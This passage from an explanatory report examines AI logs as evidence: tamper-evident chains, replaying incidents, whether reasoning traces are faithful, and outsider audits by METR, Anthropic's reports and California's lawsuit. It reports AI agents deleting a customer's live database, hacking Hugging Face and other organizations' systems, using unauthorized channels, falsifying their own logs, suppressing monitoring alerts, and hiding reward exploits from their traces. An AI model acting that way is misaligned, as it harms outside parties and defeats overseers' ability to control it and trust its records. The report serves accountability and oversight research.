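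Making sure that records would survive a crash slowed the system much more. When it waited for the disk to confirm each write, the typical delay rose to 16 milliseconds and capacity fell to about 240 requests a second. A user who waits several seconds for a chatbot's reply would not notice 16 milliseconds, but a large service would have to spread the work across many machines or write its records in batches.

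A developer could avoid the wait by answering first and saving the record afterwards. But if the machine crashed in between, an agent might already have sent its command without leaving a record. Beshane's system deals with this by giving the caller a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached the disk. If an agent can delete data or move money, it seems sensible to require that the record be saved before the agent acts.

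### What the log cannot prove

A hash chain can't reveal a conversation that the system never logged, since every hash will still match. Signed receipts also help here, because a user who kept one could ask the developer to produce the matching record. Like the chip in the Tesla case, the receipt would give an outsider evidence that the record once existed. Few people would save receipts themselves, so the app would have to do it for them.

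The chain also preserves an entry whether or not it is true, so it would not have exposed the transactions that Fujitsu inserted into Horizon. Beshane's prototype accepts the model's name, the user's identity and the time from the software that calls it, without checking any of them. A signature shows that someone with the right key signed the record, but not that the named model produced the answer.

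A dishonest developer could also keep two chains and show a different one to each auditor. The auditors can catch this if they compare roots, or if the developer has to publish every root in one place. A developer can also rewrite anything it has not yet lodged. If it lodges hourly, it has at most an hour to do so, which is usually too short for anyone to learn that a dispute is coming. An hour may be long enough when the cause is obvious at once, such as an agent deleting a customer's live database.

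A log is easier to check when several companies handled the same request. Cursor and Anthropic, for example, would normally each hold a copy of the text that passed between them. If the copies match, anyone who falsified the text would have had to alter both in the same way.

### Deleting a chat without breaking the chain

Developers can keep a log that nobody can change and still largely respect a user's right to have a chat erased. To do this, they encrypt each conversation with its own key before hashing it, so the chain contains only hashes of encrypted text, and they store the keys separately. When a user asks for deletion, the developer destroys the key. The encrypted text becomes unreadable, but its hash is unchanged, so every link in the chain still matches. The developer can also delete the encrypted text and keep only the hash.

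This works only if the developer destroys every copy of the key, including any in its backups. It also leaves any unencrypted data in place, such as the time of the chat and the account number. European privacy law may treat those details as personal data, so the developer should keep as few of them as possible.

For litigation, destroying the key amounts to destroying the chat, so a litigation hold must cover the keys as well as the log. If a developer's routine deletion program destroyed a key after the duty to preserve began, the intact chain would be no defence. It would help the other side by showing how many conversations were missing and when they took place.

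### Why a replay may give a different answer

Once investigators trust the log, they can replay it by running the same model version on the recorded inputs to see whether the model behaves the same way. A replay can fail to reproduce the behavior even if the log is accurate.

The first difficulty is finding the model. Ku and Siddiqui point out that the same model can disappear from different services at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services on February 19, 2026, but Google Cloud scheduled its withdrawal for a later date. An investigator should therefore check other hosts. A developer may also keep a retired model's weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so a court could in principle ask it to run a retired model again.

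Testing the replacement model instead can be seriously misleading, because its good behaviour is weak evidence of how the original model behaved. Ku and Siddiqui compared the answers of older models with those of the successors that the hosting company Groq recommended. Each model had to approve or decline the same 50 cases. When GPT-OSS 120B replaced Llama 3.3 70B, the usual decision changed in 19 cases (38%), and 18 of those changes were from approval to refusal. With so few cases, the true rate of change could plausibly be between 26% and 52%. The models also ran with different limits on answer length, which may explain some of the difference.

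A model's name may not identify exactly which version produced a reply. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider can silently update a model or route a request to a different one. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a reply and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents used to produce it. Without this, an outsider has to trust the developer's statement that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

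System instructions change even more often than models do. In the PocketOS case, Cursor wrote some of the agent's instructions and PocketOS wrote others, and either company could have edited them the next day. A replay with edited instructions would test a different system. The simple solution is to log the complete text the model received.

Random sampling is harder to remove. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks among them partly at random. If an agent has a 5% chance of deleting a database in a given situation, twenty replays would all end safely 36% of the time. An investigator would need 59 safe replays in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. A single replay that ends in a deletion is more informative because it shows that the model can make the mistake.

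### Variation with the randomness turned off

Developers can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word. The answers may still vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

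Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They put the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but processing was slower. A developer could therefore offer a repeatable mode for investigations, though it would not exactly reproduce an incident that happened in the ordinary mode.

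A model can word its reasons differently when it is rerun and still reach the same decision. Ku and Siddiqui tested two pairs of models, one Llama and one GPT-OSS, running each model three times on the same 50 cases at temperature zero. In each pair, the decision varied in 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case. The text of the reasons varied in 40 combinations for the Llama models and 24 for GPT-OSS. A replay of one short answer is therefore fairly dependable if only the decision matters.

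Agents are less repeatable because they make many decisions in a row. In those tests, about 0.67% of answers differed from the model's usual decision. If an agent made 50 decisions, each with that chance of differing, about 28% of replays would depart from the usual path at least once. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the tests used small models answering simple questions.

Tools cause a further problem, because the outside world has changed since the incident. An agent that repeats its steps may now find a restored database, a cancelled access key or an edited web page. Investigators can avoid this by feeding the model the tool results from the log. They can also start the replay at the step just before the mistake, so that variation in earlier steps doesn't affect the result. If the model then chooses a command it did not choose in the incident, the log contains no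 result for it, and the investigators have to simulate one.

Replays are most useful when investigators change one thing at a time. Suppose an agent deletes the data in 12 of 100 replays with its original instructions, but in only 1 of 100 with an added warning that the access key also controls live data. The missing warning probably contributed to the deletion. Running each version only once would most likely have shown no deletion. Ku and Siddiqui recommend measuring how much answers vary when the input stays the same before drawing conclusions from a change. They also dropped an earlier claim that 30 repetitions are always enough, which seems right because the true failure rate could still be about 10% after 30 safe runs.

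### Whether reasoning traces can be trusted

A model's reasoning trace can omit what influenced its answer, so it may not show why the model acted. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

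The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw nearly every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces. An investigator therefore can't rule out a cause just because it is missing from the trace. For example, an agent that obeyed instructions hidden in a web page might present the action in its trace as its own idea.

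The evidence is more encouraging for difficult tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model is less able to hide its reasoning when it can't complete the task without writing out the steps. Using a hint in a multiple-choice question takes little reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything about the hint. An agent that has to find a key, work out which server accepts it and write a command is more likely to leave its plan in the trace. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and training can make traces more or less informative, so an investigator should repeat the test on the model under investigation.

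A trace is still much better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards. The model wrote the trace before it acted, so an investigator can compare it with the action that followed. Suppose the trace includes a guess that the data belonged to a test copy, and the next entry is a command to delete that copy. The command is consistent with the guess, and replays can test whether one led to the other. Claimants should ask for the original trace, because several developers show users only a summary of it.

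### What investigators can conclude with different access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the conclusions in their invented case of the fraudulent financial product. The regulator, which has only the outputs, can show with low confidence that the assistant steered clients the wrong way. It can query the current model or build an imitation of the old one, but it can't tell whether the cause was a fault in the model or a planted document. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that investigators have no agreed way to state the uncertainty of a finding based on an imitation.

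The financial firm has the logs and reaches medium confidence. It finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the recorded safety checks ran as configured. These findings rule out some explanations but don't show what happened inside the model.

The provider, which has the model and its training data, is highly confident that poisoned training examples were the cause. Investigators with this access can compare the weights with an earlier version, or study the model's internal activity as it answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that these methods give indications rather than automatic proof, and that others often struggle to reproduce the results. The provider also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding, so an outside expert should repeat the decisive tests on the provider's machines if possible.

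The ranking of the three levels does not hold for every question. The log is better evidence of what happened, and someone with the weights but no log could study the model at length without learning what a particular customer typed. The model is better evidence of why something happened and how often it would happen again. An investigator should also consider the possibility that the model made a harmful mistake without anyone attacking the system.

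### Grading the claim about the deleted database

Crane's claim that an agent deleted PocketOS's data without being told to contains several separate claims, and each kind of access supports them differently:

| Claim | What the customer saw | Complete logs | Logs and the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the delete command | Moderate, because another program could have used the key | Strong, if a tool call matches the command Railway received | Strong |
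| Nobody told it to | Weak, because it rests on Crane's account and saved messages | Strong, if the prompts, project rules and outside text are all there | No stronger, because a replay can't recover a missing prompt |
| It thought the data belonged to a test copy | Weak, because the agent explained itself only afterwards | Moderate, if the trace contains that guess before the command | Fairly strong, if correcting the guess prevents the deletion in replays |
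| The model often makes this mistake | None, because one incident gives no rate | Weak, unless other customers' logs are available | Strong for the situations tested, weaker for everyday use |

Railway's records make the first claim very likely. The second is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. A tamper-evident log would raise confidence in the second column, because otherwise the only assurance that the records are complete comes from the companies that kept them.

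Even with complete logs, the parties might dispute what "told" means. If Crane had asked the agent to fix the credential problem by any means necessary, Anthropic could argue that this permitted a deletion, and Crane could answer that no reasonable person would read it that way. A judge or jury would have to interpret the exact words in the log.

The most useful missing record is the full text that the model received in the minutes before the command. PocketOS or Cursor may have kept it. If Anthropic's default 30-day retention period applied and nobody asked for an exception, Anthropic had deleted its copy of the April 2026 session by the end of May.

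## Logs in audits and incident investigations without a court order

A developer can also show its logs to outsiders without a lawsuit or a regulator's demand. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI soon invited outside researchers to study the agents' logs. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, so a court may have to decide who else can see the logs.

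### What OpenAI agreed to show

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions.

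The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The dates excluded two things that OpenAI had already disclosed at a conference. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI had a reason to choose July 13 as the end date, because Hugging Face cut the agents off that day, but the later events were at least as relevant to whether OpenAI could control its models.

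METR could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for data, but it could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the main model, an internal prototype that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". METR therefore could not replay the incident to test its causes.

### How METR found that logs were missing

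OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit. METR started with about 80 transcripts, each the log of one agent's run with its full reasoning trace, and part of the agents' message board. It asked for more transcripts and received about 200. The complete board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day.

On August 3 METR proposed collecting a broader set of data to check whether it had seen everything relevant. It was willing to continue without this data if its report described the gap, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take much longer. When a developer refuses a request, an evaluator that depends on the developer's consent can do little besides publish the gap or withdraw.

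METR then measured the gap by checking messages from the board against its transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but it could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched again and traced six of the 15. It then ran a larger test on about 300 messages and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

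This time METR linked 99 of 100 random messages to its transcripts. With a sample of that size, the true share could be as low as about 95%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimated that it held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A claimant in a lawsuit could use the same method to estimate how many logs a developer had left out, if a second system had recorded the same events.

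The additional transcripts changed the findings. Only on the third visit did METR learn that some agents had falsified parts of their own logs.

### Using AI to read the logs

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 3 million, the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained nearly 3 billion words, which would take one person almost 100 working years to read. METR therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, for most of the reading.

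The researchers checked samples by hand and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the model left a large amount of data out of an early chart. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying to them but could not rule it out. A second check by another company's model would have been useful, though OpenAI might have objected to sending the logs to that model.

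METR's main findings depended on different records:

| Finding | Records behind it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Message board | Agents also used a few other channels |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, which an AI model sorted | Sorting errors |
| About 60% of a group of 100 mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Reasoning traces, which an AI model sorted | METR did not check the sorting in detail |
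| At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of commands | The larger set of transcripts | Subtler falsification could have escaped notice |
| No agent seems to have erased its earlier records | Transcripts up to July 13 | Agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems after that date |

The last two findings matter for any investigation of an agent because the agent may be able to damage the evidence. The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed them, but it would expose a later erasure.

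### What METR could publish

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it commented on several drafts. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says the report marks every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

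METR's 91-page report still reveals more than OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* notes that OpenAI's report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning.

The logs apparently stayed at OpenAI, which made late corrections difficult. While editing elsewhere, METR added a story about an agent that had agreed to sacrifice its own task for the others, but METR could not confirm that the agent did so. Evaluators should keep their access to the logs until they publish.

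OpenAI did not pay METR, but it supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. METR's dependence on future invitations seems a bigger problem than the credits. The researchers acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call it independent. That goes too far, because METR stated its limits openly and published findings that reflect badly on OpenAI's controls. But the commenter was right that OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time.

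### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much less material when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers read Anthropic's account of its evidence rather than the logs themselves.

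The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic presumably chose the examples, so METR could not tell how typical they were.

METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities will become a weaker reason as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that this kind of assessment would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

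Anthropic has since loosened its terms. In October, it announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six evaluators moved in, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Greater access has not led to more published evidence. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. METR also remained free to express doubts. In its *Review of the "Risks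 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Preparing logs for an outsider can also reveal a developer's own mistakes. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it noticed that the scan had missed some, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. It could find the January incident only because it had kept the transcript for seven months, which a 30-day deletion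 rule would have prevented.

### California's lawsuit over the same incident

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started investigating OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Bonta sued in San Francisco on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and had misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab faces the same challenge and that it had shared information with Bonta's office.

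No demand for OpenAI to preserve or disclose particular logs appears to have become public by early December, and OpenAI has not said publicly what it shared. But the lawsuit allows the state to use discovery to ask for the records METR studied, the ones METR could not get, and METR's private draft.

Logs from before June 26 may be especially useful to the state, because Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". They would support that claim if OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents were using unauthorized message boards, but would help much less if staff found those logs only after the attack. Staff messages and records of who opened the logs, and when, could show when staff found out.

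By July 21, when it announced the incident, OpenAI probably had a duty to preserve the evidence. The duty should extend to the encrypted model, because a judge could order the supervised replays that METR could not run.

A court can also examine a developer's reasons for withholding data. OpenAI told METR that it could not feasibly reconstruct the exact time of every action with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the times instead, usually to within about 12 seconds, but one estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI did retrieve exact times for 20 actions so that METR could check its method. California could ask how much it would cost to retrieve the remaining times, and a judge could decide whether the expense was proportionate.

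### The White House accord

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Four of the six had already taken part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

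The accord, as publicly described, does not guarantee auditors access to logs. Anthropic describes a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", which a company could apparently fulfil by hiring a firm that reads only an internal risk report. There seems to be no specific penalty for breaking the pledge, though a company that falsely advertised an audit could face a deception claim like the one California has made about OpenAI's safety promises.

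Hiring an auditor also doesn't guarantee that the auditor will be independent or capable. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Illinois's audit law will require some outside review from 2028.

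### Consent and compulsion compared

| | Consent | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | METR published its Hugging Face report 28 days after agreeing terms | The publishers suing OpenAI waited about 20 months from their request for chat logs to the less redacted sample |
| Scope | The developer can exclude dates, questions and systems | A judge or statute sets the limits, and the outsider can challenge a refusal |
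| Expertise | Evaluators often specialize in AI models and can talk freely with the developer's staff | Lawyers and regulators usually have to hire experts |
| Independence | The evaluator may depend on the developer for money or future access | The developer does not choose the investigator, but each side in a lawsuit wants to win |
| Publication | The developer can usually redact the report | Protective orders keep most logs private, though some become public in court |
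| Penalty for withholding | Bad publicity | Fines, court sanctions or an adverse inference |

The difference in speed is partly due to the type of log. Test runs contain no conversations with ordinary users, so OpenAI could show METR complete transcripts without first removing personal details from millions of chats. An evaluator's request to study ChatGPT conversations would raise the same privacy problems as the publishers' request did, even if OpenAI consented.

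The threat of compulsion can make developers less willing to share logs voluntarily. Bonta's case against OpenAI cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a developer's lawyers may conclude that it should disclose less. But a developer that expects a subpoena anyway has less to lose by inviting outsiders early, and may gain some credit for it.

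### Protecting secrets without withholding the logs

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are legitimate. METR also left the names of some outside services out of the Hugging Face report because nobody had yet publicly linked them to the incident. OpenAI's limit of 30 quotations from reasoning traces is harder to justify, unless the other passages revealed something about how it trains its models.

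Secure review on the developer's premises deals with much of this, but it does not stop the developer from choosing the dates or redacting an awkward finding. A neutral person could settle disputes over redactions, much as a judge can privately inspect an alleged trade secret. The evaluator should at least be able to publish a list of what it asked for and did not receive.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and ideally to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The LessWrong reader who criticized OpenAI's terms wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, through legislation if necessary. The board can subpoena records, so it doesn't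 need the airline's consent. Federal law keeps the board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though the parties can still obtain the underlying evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would give developers less reason to fear an honest investigation, and claimants could still demand the logs.
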